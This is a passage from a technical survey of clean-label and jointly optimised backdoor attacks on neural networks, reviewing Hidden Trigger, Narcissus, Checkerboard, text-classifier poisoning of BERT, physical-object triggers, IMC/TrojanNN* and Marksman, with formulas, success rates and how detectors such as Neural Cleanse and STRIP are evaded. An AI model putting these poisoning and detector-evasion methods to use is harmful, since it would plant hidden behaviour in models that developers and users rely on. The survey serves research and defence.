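Anyone who finds one of these poisoned images also finds the trigger. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by leaving the trigger out of the training data altogether. Their attack extends feature collision, the method behind Poison Frogs. Let b be an image from the target class, s an image from the source class and T(s) the same image with the trigger pasted on. The attacker computes a poison z that minimises

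‖φ(z) − φ(T(s))‖², subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε,

where φ again gives an image's position in feature space. T(s) takes the place of the single chosen image, so retraining the last layer moves the decision boundary past source images with the trigger.

A single poison might work only for one source image with the trigger in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore computed many poisons together, drawing new source images and new trigger positions at every step, so that the poisons moved towards the triggered images as a group.

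In the main experiment, the victim retrained the last layer of AlexNet to tell two ImageNet classes apart, using 800 clean images of the target class and 100 poisons. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture and was placed at random. On source images with the trigger, accuracy was 98.7% for a clean model and 43.7% for the poisoned one, so the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time. With 400 poisons it succeeded 78.6% of the time, about as often as an attack that used mislabelled images with a visible trigger (77.7%).

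With two classes, every error counts as a success for the attacker, so these figures are weak evidence that the attacker can choose the class the model assigns. Saha and colleagues also tested 20 classes, where the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time for a source class chosen in advance. When they tried to make the trigger work on images from any class, the success rate fell to 30.7%, compared with 5% by chance. They attribute the drop to the variety of the source images, which a small set of poisoned images cannot represent well.

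Like Poison Frogs, the attack also depends on frozen features. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, the success rate fell from about 50% to 35% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hidden trigger attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch. The *Sleeper Agent* attack uses gradient matching instead of feature collision, and was the first of this kind to work on such networks.

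Saha and colleagues tested one defence, spectral signatures, which looks for images whose features stand out statistically from the rest of their class. They specified which class to search and let the defence remove 135 images. For eight of the ten pairs of classes, it removed none of the 100 poisoned images. For the other two, it removed 55 and 8. The poisoned images and the clean target images were too close in feature space for the method to separate them.

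### Narcissus: designing the trigger for the target class

Tsipras and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both used arbitrary triggers, which have nothing to do with the target class until training links the two. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, argue that this is why such attacks need so many poisoned images. They instead computed the trigger δ that makes a surrogate model f most confident in the target class:

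δ* = argmin Σ J(f(x + δ), c), summed over the available images x of class c, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The minimisation uses steps like those of targeted PGD, but finds one perturbation that works on many images. The images already belong to c, so the trigger pushes them further inside the class. Zeng and colleagues expect the direction of this push to depend mostly on what the class looks like and little on its boundaries with other classes, so the attacker doesn't need images from the victim's other classes.

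That makes the attack possible for someone who contributes only part of a dataset, such as a person who supplies photographs of himself for a face-recognition system. The attacker trains the surrogate on public images of a similar kind, then briefly on the target class. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet as the public data, with no overlap in classes. The attacker adds the trigger to a few target-class images and triples its strength at test time.

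The results, with no pixel value in the training images changed by more than 16, were as follows.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% |
| PubFig (photographs of 83 public figures) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% |

The attacker poisons 0.5% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but about 10% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The poisoned share of the whole training set varies much less.

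On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues measured success rates of 3.21% for the label-consistent attack, 4.87% for the hidden trigger attack and 6.00% for Sleeper Agent, with 25 poisoned images for each attack. These rates are consistent with the earlier papers, because Tsipras and colleagues had needed 75 to 300 images. Poisoning more of the target class makes the older attacks work. With 70% of the class poisoned, the label-consistent attack passed 90% success, but accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to around 85%, which a developer could notice by checking each class separately.

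A trigger computed this way is itself an adversarial perturbation, so it might also fool a clean network. The important control is therefore to measure how often the same trigger, at the same strength, succeeds on an unpoisoned model. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean model on CIFAR-10, but they list the same number in a test of a different trigger, so it is unclear which trigger, if any, the images carried.

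Several defences did badly against Narcissus. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. It flagged nothing, because it assumes a small patch and the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the network, but the attack still succeeded at least 90.8% of the time. A stronger method that repeatedly reconstructs triggers and trains the network to ignore them gave erratic results. It began removing genuine features of the classes before it had removed the backdoor, and accuracy on clean images fell.

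A detector that looks for unnaturally fine detail in images identified the original trigger every time. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smoother patterns, which reduced the detection rate to 59%. The smoother trigger still succeeded 90.3% of the time. However, it needed 400 poisoned images, and clean accuracy was more than two points lower than without an attack.

### What the perturbation does in each attack

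All three attacks perturb correctly labelled images from the target class, but for different reasons.

| Attack | Effect of the perturbation on a training image | Trigger in the training data | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Pushes it away from the target class, so that the trigger has to explain the label | Yes, a separate pattern | A surrogate trained on the same or similar classes |
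| Saha and colleagues | Moves it close to triggered source images in feature space | No | Source and target images, and the victim's feature extractor |
| Zeng and colleagues | Pushes it further into the target class; the perturbation is the trigger | Yes | Target-class images and public images of a similar kind |

The first and third rows are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the naive attack fails because a network ignores a trigger whenever the rest of the image is enough to predict the label. By that explanation, Narcissus should fail too, because its images are easier to classify than the originals. Zeng and colleagues argue that their trigger already resembles the features a network uses for the class, so the network has much less to learn during training.

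*Checkerboard* shows that even this resemblance isn't necessary. The attacker changes the images only by adding a fixed trigger pattern that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 poisoned images and a trigger strength of 10 grey levels. Tsipras and colleagues' naive attack had failed with over sixty times as many poisoned images.

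The difference lies in how much the pattern stands out. *Checkerboard* looks for the pattern δ that shifts images furthest relative to how much they vary naturally, which means maximising

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance of the pixel values in natural images. A change in a direction in which natural images vary a lot, such as overall brightness, contributes little to this score, while a change in a direction in which they hardly vary contributes a lot. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If that is all the attacker assumes about Σ, the best pattern alternates from each pixel to the next. The formula measures only how distinctive the pattern is, and whether a network learns it is a separate question that the experiments have to answer.

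The naive attack therefore fails partly because of its trigger. A small patch in the corner has trouble competing with the image content, but a pattern spread over the whole image can succeed without hard-to-classify images or a surrogate model. The poisoned images can still amount to a large share of a class when classes are small. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, *Checkerboard* reports over 83% success with 0.4% of the training set poisoned, which is 520 images, or about 40% of an average class.

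### Clean-label backdoors in text

Text is harder than images to poison without changing the label, because an attacker cannot make tiny changes to words as they can to pixels. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it is hard to insert a trigger that fits the text and doesn't distort its meaning.

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) have the attacker look for examples that are already hard to classify instead of making them hard. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the victim's training data, finds the target-class texts to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability of belonging to that class, and adds the trigger to them. One such text might be a positive film review that reads like a negative one.

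The experiments used four triggers: an inserted sentence such as "I watched this movie", rare strings such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and rewriting the text in a Biblical style. The attacks targeted four kinds of model, trained to detect hate speech or to judge whether film reviews were positive. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate over all 48 combinations was 42.2% with randomly chosen texts and 67.7% with the hardest ones. When the inserted sentence was used against the language model BERT on IMDB film reviews, the success rate was 10% with random texts and 62% with the hardest ones.

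Part of the average gain probably comes from failed training runs. In one of the runs with randomly chosen texts, clean accuracy was 49.9% on a task with two labels, no better than guessing, and the attack never succeeded. Five others had a success rate of zero and an identical clean accuracy of 86.0%, which suggests the model gave every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the gain is about 20 points instead of 25.

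The results vary widely. Attacks using rare words in the IMDB reviews succeeded 93.9% of the time against BERT but only 5.3% against RoBERTa, a closely related model. The attacker also needs to read the whole training set, much more than Narcissus requires.

Kirci and Gursoy tested no defences. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a defence for language models that measures how strongly each word or word fragment shifts the prediction towards a class. This method suits triggers made of particular words, including medical terms that look normal in a medical text. It may have more difficulty finding a Biblical style or an unusual sentence structure, because these are spread over many words.

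### Real objects as triggers

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) uses an ordinary object as a hidden trigger, one that never appears in the poisoned images. The attacker collects photographs of the source class with the object, such as an employee wearing sunglasses, and perturbs images of the target class so that training on them has the same effect as training on those photographs mislabeled as the target class. At test time, the employee triggers the backdoor by putting on the sunglasses.

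The most effective version used gradient matching. When the victim retrained the whole network, 30 poisoned face photographs gave the sunglasses trigger a 99.1% success rate. A tennis ball next to a cat made the model classify the image as a koala 75.3% of the time, and a phone made it classify the image as a red panda 61.5% of the time. The animal tests were harder because the objects varied in size and position. For each object, poisoned images made up 10% of the target class.

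The older methods did poorly here. The label-consistent attack used a digital picture of the object in the training data and the real object at test time. Its average success rate never passed 1% when the victim retrained the whole network. The attack depends on the network recognising a fixed pattern, but a real object looks different in every photograph. In a separate comparison, the original hidden trigger attack reached 1.1% at most, while Sleeper Agent reached 62.9% with the tennis ball and 51.1% with the phone.

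The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture. With the tennis ball, poisons computed on one architecture never succeeded more than 2.4% of the time on another. Poisons computed on four architectures together succeeded between 37.2% and 93.7% of the time, but the victim's architecture was always one of the four.

Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences, and most did not stop the attack. Two filters found some of the poisoned images but often removed many clean ones. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the suspect network to imitate a cleaned-up copy of itself, was also fairly effective. *Checkerboard* reports that none of 19 defences consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy. *HalluProbe* (2026), which proposes a backdoor detector for models that handle both images and text, suggests that defenders may do better to look for odd behaviour when the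 model is in use, since clean-label poisons are hard to find in the data.

### The target class is still fixed in advance

In the attacks by Tsipras and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, the attacker must choose the target class before training but can choose almost any input at test time. The hidden trigger attacks work best when the attacker also chooses the source class in advance. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, for example, the sunglasses were a trigger for one person to pass as one other person.

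This restriction comes partly from the correct labels. A dirty-label attacker can put any label on any image, but a clean-label attacker can only link a trigger to the class that the poisoned images belong to. A trigger that appears only on birds does not teach the network to predict "truck". To target trucks too, the attacker needs truck images and a second trigger, although some later clean-label attacks can target every class. Narcissus reduces the preparation because the attacker can train the surrogate on public images once and then adapt it to each new target class, but the victim still has to train on the new poisons.

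## Input-model co-optimisation: changing the image and the model together

Most of the backdoor attacks so far change both the model and the test image, but they plan the two changes separately. Gu and colleagues, for example, picked a sticker first and then trained a detector to respond to it. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) compute the two changes together, which they call input-model co-optimisation (IMC). The attacker chooses a set of images and a target class for each, then adjusts the images and the model until the altered model puts each altered image in its chosen class. As in BadNets, the attacker supplies the trained model.

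### One objective for three attacks

Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model, θ for the altered weights, T for the set of chosen images and c(x₀) for the class the attacker wants for image x₀. The attacker looks for

min over θ in F_δ(θ₀) of the average, over all x₀ in T, of [ min J(x, c(x₀); θ) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner minimisation finds a targeted adversarial example against the model θ. The outer minimisation finds the model on which those examples work best. F_δ(θ₀) is the set of models whose outputs on other inputs differ from the original model's by at most δ on average, so δ limits the change to the model just as ε limits the change to the image.

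Co-optimisation has a similar form to adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist the worst perturbation, but its inner step minimises the loss for a wrong class instead of maximising the loss for the correct one. The network therefore learns to assign the wrong class to the perturbed image.

Restricting the objective gives three familiar attacks:

- If δ = 0 and T contains one image, the model cannot change, and the attacker is computing an ordinary targeted adversarial example.
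- If ε = 0, the images cannot change. This is a poisoning attack with the same goal as Poison Frogs, on one image or several.
- If every image gets the same perturbation and the same target class, the perturbation is a trigger and the attack is a backdoor.

### Efficacy, fidelity and specificity

Pang and colleagues say the attacker has three aims. Efficacy is the probability that the altered model assigns to the target class, and an attack succeeds if this exceeds a threshold κ. Fidelity is how closely the altered image resembles the original, and they measure its loss by the largest change to any pixel value. Specificity is how little the attack affects other inputs, and its loss is the share of other test images to which the altered and original models assign different classes.

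The attacker cannot achieve all three goals perfectly, because an unaltered model will normally classify an unaltered image correctly. Changing only the model preserves fidelity but reduces specificity, and changing only the image does the reverse. The important question is how much of one the attacker must give up to gain some of the other.

To solve the problem, Pang and colleagues replace the two limits with penalties and minimise

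J(x, c; θ) + λ · (fidelity loss) + ν · (specificity loss).

The attacker alternates between changing the image and changing the model. With the model fixed, the attacker uses PGD to move the image towards the target class. With the image fixed, the attacker retrains the model on its original training data mixed with copies of the altered image, so that it learns to put that image in the target class. A larger λ makes the attack rely more on changing the model, and a larger ν makes it rely more on changing the image. The procedure usually settled within 20 rounds.

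They also prove that changing the weights to lower the loss on the current image lowers the joint objective, provided that the image is the best one within its bound. PGD only approximates the best image, and the proof ignores the limit on the model. The proof therefore supports alternating between updates to the image and the model, but doesn't guarantee that the attacker finds the best possible pair.

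### The leverage effect

Pang and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions, and images of traffic signs. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random test images, gave each a random target class, and used the remaining test images to measure side effects. The last column below gives the average drop in accuracy when the attacker changed only the model and required 90% confidence in the target class.

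| Dataset | Classes | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost to poisoning alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.23% | 0.12 |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 94.56% | 3.83 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 88.18% | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99.12% | 0.27 |

Random targets are a reasonable test of control over the class because they include both difficult and easy classes. However, the trade-off results cover only successful attacks. Pang and colleagues also describe their procedure for a single image and say that extending it to several is straightforward, so the results seem to describe 1,000 separate attacks. A single model that misclassified 1,000 chosen images, each as the class the attacker chose for it, would give the attacker much more control.

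Pang and colleagues report both losses on a relative scale. A fidelity loss of 1 is the perturbation that PGD needs against the original model, and a specificity loss of 1 is the level of side effects from poisoning alone. On traffic signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. They call this large reduction in side effects from a small perturbation the leverage effect.

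It also works in the other direction. On CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of the side effects of poisoning reduced the necessary perturbation by 37%. (The sentence reporting this result says that specificity loss fell, but it must mean fidelity loss.)

In absolute terms, the improvement is small on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 0.27 points on traffic signs, so halving the side effects recovers about 0.13 points. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, or about 11 of the 9,000 remaining test images, and a tenth of that is about one image. A user who checked the model's accuracy would be unlikely to notice either attack. The attacker has a better reason to perturb the image as well on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

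How the attacker divides the change between image and model also affects which detectors catch the attack. Pang and colleagues tested two detectors that look for unusual inputs and one that looks for a sharply bent decision boundary, a sign that someone has altered the model around a particular image. On the ImageNet subset, raising the relative fidelity loss from 0 to 0.35 increased the input detectors' success from 17% to 53% and from 16% to 47%, but reduced the boundary detector's from 63% to 44%. The attacker can choose a compromise that none of the three detects reliably, but cannot fully evade all three at once.

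### The amplification effect

In a second comparison, Pang and colleagues fixed the two losses and measured confidence in the target class. On skin lesions, perturbing only the image gave a confidence of about 0.25 at a relative fidelity loss of 0.2, and poisoning only the model gave about 0.4 at a relative specificity loss of 0.2. The joint attack, with both losses at 0.2, exceeded 0.8. On all four datasets, the joint attack could reach a confidence of 1, while neither method alone passed 0.9 even at the largest loss allowed.

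They call this amplification because 0.8 is more than the sum of 0.25 and 0.4. But confidence is a probability, and probabilities do not add this way. Suppose the original model gives the target class a probability of 2%. In log-odds, the scale on which a classifier's scores add, going from 2% to 25% is a rise of 2.8, and going from 2% to 40% is a rise of 3.5. Applying both rises gives a probability of about 92%, without either change strengthening the other. The real figures are averages over many images, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that confidence can exceed 0.8 without any interaction between the two changes.

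The reported figures compare the joint attack with changing only the image or only the model. They show that changing both works much better than changing one, but they are weaker evidence for planning the changes together. A better control would be an attacker who changes both within the same limits but plans the changes separately, poisoning the model first and then running PGD against it.

### The spherical cap

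Pang and colleagues explain both effects with a simplified geometric picture, in which the boundary between two classes is flat near the chosen image and lies at a distance h from it. An attacker who changes only the image has to move it the whole distance, while one who changes only the model has to push the boundary out to the image, which creates a bulge. Pang and colleagues treat this bulge as a spherical cap of height h, where a spherical cap is the piece that a flat cut slices off a sphere.

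Any other input inside the cap also changes class. If inputs are spread evenly through that region, the number affected is proportional to the cap's volume. The joint attack moves the image a fraction z of the way to the boundary, so the cap only has to be (1 − z)h high.

In d dimensions, the volume of a cap of height h on a sphere of radius r is proportional to

∫ sinᵈ(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = arccos(1 − h/r).

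For a shallow cap, where h is much smaller than r, the upper limit is about √(2h/r) and sin(t) is close to t. The volume is then roughly proportional to h raised to the power (d + 1)/2.

Pang and colleagues plot the effect for 50 dimensions, which makes the power 25.5. If the perturbation covers 10% of the distance, the cap is 90% as high, and its volume falls to 0.9^25.5, or about 7% of the original. This removes about 93% of the side effects. The volume falls so fast because a lower cap is also narrower in the other 49 directions. In two dimensions, the same perturbation would remove only about 15% of the side effects.

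Changing both the image and the model also gives a form of amplification, because once a perturbation has moved the image part of the way to the target class, a small bulge in the model's decision boundary can cover the rest.

They prove that the proportion of side effects avoided is always greater than the proportion of the perturbation used. Avoiding 11% of the side effects by using 10% of the perturbation would satisfy this, so the proof does not establish that the effect is large. Its size depends on the number of dimensions.

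The measured curves bend in the predicted direction, but far less than the formula implies for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions, moving the image 1% of the way to the boundary should remove practically all the side effects. On traffic signs, applying 5% of the perturbation left about half of the side effects. Solving the shallow-cap formula for d, the number of dimensions, gives about 25 for the traffic-sign result and about 4 for the CIFAR-10 result.

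The assumption of evenly spread inputs probably explains part of the gap. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the number of dimensions that matter is likely much smaller than the number of pixels. The original boundary may also be curved rather than flat, which would change how the bulge's volume grows with its height.

A more basic problem is that the picture places all the side effects in a small region next to the chosen image, where there would be hardly any other test photographs. Yet poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points on the ImageNet subset. Much of that loss presumably occurs because retraining changes the boundary in other regions, which the cap does not describe. The geometry helps explain why the curve bends, but it doesn't predict how much.

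### Adversarial retraining

Pang and colleagues next tried to clean the altered models by adversarial retraining, which means training them further on adversarial examples computed against their current weights. They had not designed the joint attack to resist this retraining.

Adversarial retraining made the models much more resistant to ordinary PGD but did little against the joint attack (IMC). On skin lesions, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time even with its largest perturbation, while IMC succeeded almost 80% of the time. Pang and colleagues attribute this to amplification and conclude that adversarial retraining is generally ineffective against IMC.

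The paper describes the joint attack's perturbation on skin lesions as two orders of magnitude smaller than PGD's, but the limits it lists differ by a factor of 30. This factor varies widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Largest PGD perturbation | Largest joint-attack perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 15 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
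| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

The smallest of these perturbations may be too small to matter in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the default bound of 8/255 suggests, a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level on the usual 0–255 scale. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round the change away.

On skin lesions and the ImageNet subset, the change to the model must therefore account for almost all of the attack's success. The backdoor that survived retraining was close to a memorised wrong answer for one image. Its survival is not very surprising, because adversarial retraining corrects mistakes around the images it trains on, and the attacker's image came from the test set. The experiment shows that adversarial retraining can miss a poisoned answer, but it provides little evidence about whether a perturbation makes that answer harder to remove.

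### A shared trigger

The same method can optimise a backdoor. TrojanNN, an earlier attack, fixes the shape and position of a patch, chooses pixel values that strongly activate particular neurons, and then retrains the model to respond to the patch. Retraining can change what those neurons respond to, leaving the patch poorly matched to the finished model. Pang and colleagues' version, TrojanNN*, avoids this by alternately updating the patch and the model.

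The gain is clearest when the trigger is small or faint. TrojanNN* raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points on traffic signs, using a patch 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent. It raised the rate by 36 points on CIFAR-10, using a smaller and more opaque patch.

TrojanNN*'s trigger and model were also optimised to score well on the measures used by two detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. STRIP blends each incoming image with clean images and checks whether the model stays unusually confident, as it would if a trigger dominated the blend. This optimisation made both detectors perform much worse against TrojanNN* than against TrojanNN.

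As a countermeasure, Pang and colleagues combined the two detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. They added the trigger that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed to a clean image, blended that image with the incoming one in varying proportions, and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. If the incoming image also carries a trigger, one of the two triggers dominates at every proportion, so the uncertainty stays low. The combination raised STRIP's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by less than 0.2, and helped least with small triggers. Against the original TrojanNN, it did worse than STRIP alone.

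A later benchmark, *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), gives better evidence that planning the two changes together helps. It compared eight backdoor attacks, including IMC with a shared trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a 7 × 7 pixel patch at 80% transparency, IMC succeeded 96.6% of the time. None of the other six attacks that could be tested succeeded more than 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With a smaller but fully opaque patch, every attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, so joint optimisation matters most when the trigger has to be faint.

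The benchmark also limits the earlier conclusion about adversarial retraining. Against IMC with a shared trigger, retraining lowered the success rate by 89.7 points, from 100% to about 10%, though clean accuracy also fell by 11.4 points. STRIP detected 99% of the triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A shared trigger is probably easier to remove than a misclassification planted for one image, because it works on images of every kind, including those used for retraining.

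IMC regained most of its effectiveness when the attacker planned for each defence. To resist adversarial retraining, for example, *TrojanZoo* combined adversarial training with backdoor training from the start, so that retraining had little left to change. Without such planning, the attack is fairly easy to detect. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) reports an independent test on 200 CIFAR-10 models with IMC backdoors and 200 clean ones. Six detectors told them apart with 73.5% to 98.75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

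With TrojanNN*, the attacker can apply the trigger to any image, but it always leads to the same class. The original joint attack allows a different class for each image, provided the attacker has the images in advance. Marksman, which trains a model together with a trigger generator, is meant to let the attacker choose both the image and the class freely.

### What the attacker needs

The joint attack assumes that the attacker controls the training. The attacker sets the weights, can compute gradients through the model and has training data. Someone who can only put poisoned images on the web has none of this access. Pang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers often build on pretrained models from untrusted sources. They leave the case of attackers without access to the model for later work.

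This route is realistic, but the developer may change the model after downloading it. *TrojanZoo* measured how well the shared-trigger attack, IMC, survived these changes. When the developer retrained every layer on the same dataset, IMC still succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a BadNets-style attack. When the developer moved a model from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, IMC succeeded 14.3% of the time and the BadNets-style attack 77.0%. *TrojanZoo* attributes this to the jointly optimised trigger and model fitting their original data too closely. An attacker who does not know what the model will be used for may therefore do better with a simple sticker.

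The attacker also has to know the chosen images before releasing the model. For any other image, the attacker needs either a shared trigger or an ordinary adversarial example. An attacker with this much access could skip the perturbation on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs, because poisoning alone has little effect on accuracy there.

### Does adversarial training make backdoors worse?

If someone can attack both the training data and the test images, a defence against one might affect the other. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarial training made a simple clean-label backdoor more effective. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the target class, without perturbing the images in any other way. (On ImageNet this must mean 5% of the class, since no single class makes up 5% of the dataset.)

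| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns that a small perturbation could change. The network then relies more on bold, stable features, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. This explanation fits less well with their finding that adversarial training also helped a much subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small region of the image. That trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

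The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. It suggested the narrower claim that robust networks use different features and so more readily learn triggers that are consistent with the label. This claim seems better supported, since the main experiments used only clean-label attacks.

Later experiments show that the result depends on the kind of adversarial training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the clean-label sticker attack on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation bounds. The backdoor succeeded more often as the bound rose, and its success rate was still 100% at a bound of 12 on the 0–255 scale. At 16, its success rate fell close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

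Training on images with slightly displaced pixels worked much better, probably because the displacement distorts the sticker. The sticker attack's success rate fell to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. This training did not work well against a pattern blended across the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training with a bound of 4 reduced that attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%.

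A defender does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%. The label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 88.64% to 0.18%. However, average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. Few developers would accept a loss of nearly 13 points without a specific reason to suspect poisoning.

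Two later results also differ on whether adversarial training weakens a backdoor. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training with PGD reduced a backdoor's success rate from about 100% to between 0% and 5%. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three different networks more robust to PGD but did not lower the backdoor's success rate on any of them, even though the trigger was itself an adversarial perturbation.

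## Marksman: one trigger generator for every target class

Poison Frogs, the label-consistent backdoors and the joint attack all make the attacker settle something before training, whether the image, the target class or both. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) describe a backdoor that leaves both choices open until test time. They want a classifier f and a trigger function T such that

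f(x) = y and f(T(c, x)) = c, for every input x and every class c,

where y is the correct class of x. With such a model, an attacker could pass off a photograph of an airplane as a truck today and as a frog tomorrow.

As in the joint attack, the attacker trains the model and hands it to the victim. The victim may check it for backdoors before using it, and the attacker can later submit any input.

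### Earlier trigger generators

Marksman builds on attacks that replace the fixed trigger with a trigger generator, a neural network that computes a new pattern for each image. This helps the attacker because many defences look for something that all triggered images share. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that pruning, trigger reconstruction and STRIP all work best when every triggered image carries the same trigger.

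*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) trains a generator and a classifier together. Some training images carry their own trigger and the attacker's label, and others are clean and correctly labelled. A third group carries triggers that the generator made for different images, again with correct labels, so the classifier learns to ignore a trigger on the wrong image. The training also penalises the ratio

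‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

which is large when the generator g gives two different images x and x′ nearly the same pattern. Without this penalty, the generator ends up producing one pattern for everything.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) published LIRA a year before Marksman and reported success rates of 100% on several datasets. LIRA also trains the two networks together but limits the pattern to faint noise. In both attacks, the attacker still fixes the target for each image before training.

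Other attacks let the attacker choose the target class, but from only a few. Doan and colleagues cite one in which the strength of the trigger selects one of up to four classes. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) hides separate triggers in the red, green and blue channels of an image, which allows three target classes.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) came closer to Marksman by training a trigger generator jointly with the model for several target classes. Doan and colleagues say that Marksman is, to their knowledge, the first attack of its kind that can reach any class. The 2020 paper makes that claim debatable, but its generator produced patches from random numbers, while Marksman's computes a faint pattern for a particular image and class.

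### A separate trigger for each class

Planting a different patch for each class is the obvious way to reach them all, but it scales badly. The network has to distinguish the patches as well as detect them, and each added class leaves fewer poisoned examples per patch. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so if the attacker poisons 10% of the images and divides those equally among the patches, each patch appears on only 50.

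Poisoning more images makes the patches easier to learn but leaves fewer clean images for learning the real task, so clean accuracy falls. Doan and colleagues tested this approach using patches, faint reflections of other pictures, and slight warps of the image as triggers.

### Training the generator and the classifier

Marksman uses one generator, g(c, x), for all the classes. It takes an image and a target class and returns a pattern, which the attacker adds to the image:

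T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13 grey levels on the 0–255 scale. The generator is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then expands it back into an image. It receives the target class as a list of numbers learned during training, so adding a class requires another list but not another generator.

With θ for the classifier's weights and J for the loss, the attacker looks for

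min over θ of Σ J(f(x), y) + α Σ J(f(x + g(c, x)), c).

The first sum covers clean images and keeps the classifier accurate. The second covers poisoned images, each with a target class c other than its own, and trains the classifier to assign c to images carrying the generator's pattern for c. The weight α balances the two.

The generator in this formula has to be the best one for the current classifier, which makes this a two-level problem. Its weights minimise

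Σ J(f(x + g(c, x)), c) − β‖g(c, x)‖₂.

The first term is the loss that targeted PGD minimises, but here the attacker adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image. The second term rewards larger patterns. The attack is meant to be invisible, so ε limits the change to each pixel value. Within that limit, the second term spreads the pattern over the whole image instead of concentrating it in a few pixels.

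Doan and colleagues used β = 1 and α = 0.8, and found that β made little difference. They write in their supplement that setting α to 1 removes the backdoor from training. This doesn't fit the formula above, so in their experiments α probably weighted the clean loss and 1 − α the backdoor loss.

Doan and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and training the generator, since solving the problem exactly would mean finding the best generator again after every change to the classifier. They keep two copies of the generator. The classifier trains on patterns from a frozen copy, while a working copy trains against the classifier at every step. The working copy replaces the frozen one only occasionally, for example after each pass through the training data, because changing the classifier's patterns at every step made training very slow.

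### Attacking one image

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of an airplane as a truck. The attacker gives the photograph and the class "truck" to the generator, which returns a pattern the same size as the photograph. The attacker adds the pattern to the photograph and submits the result, which the model should classify as a truck. To get "frog" instead, the attacker runs the generator again on the original photograph with "frog" as the class.

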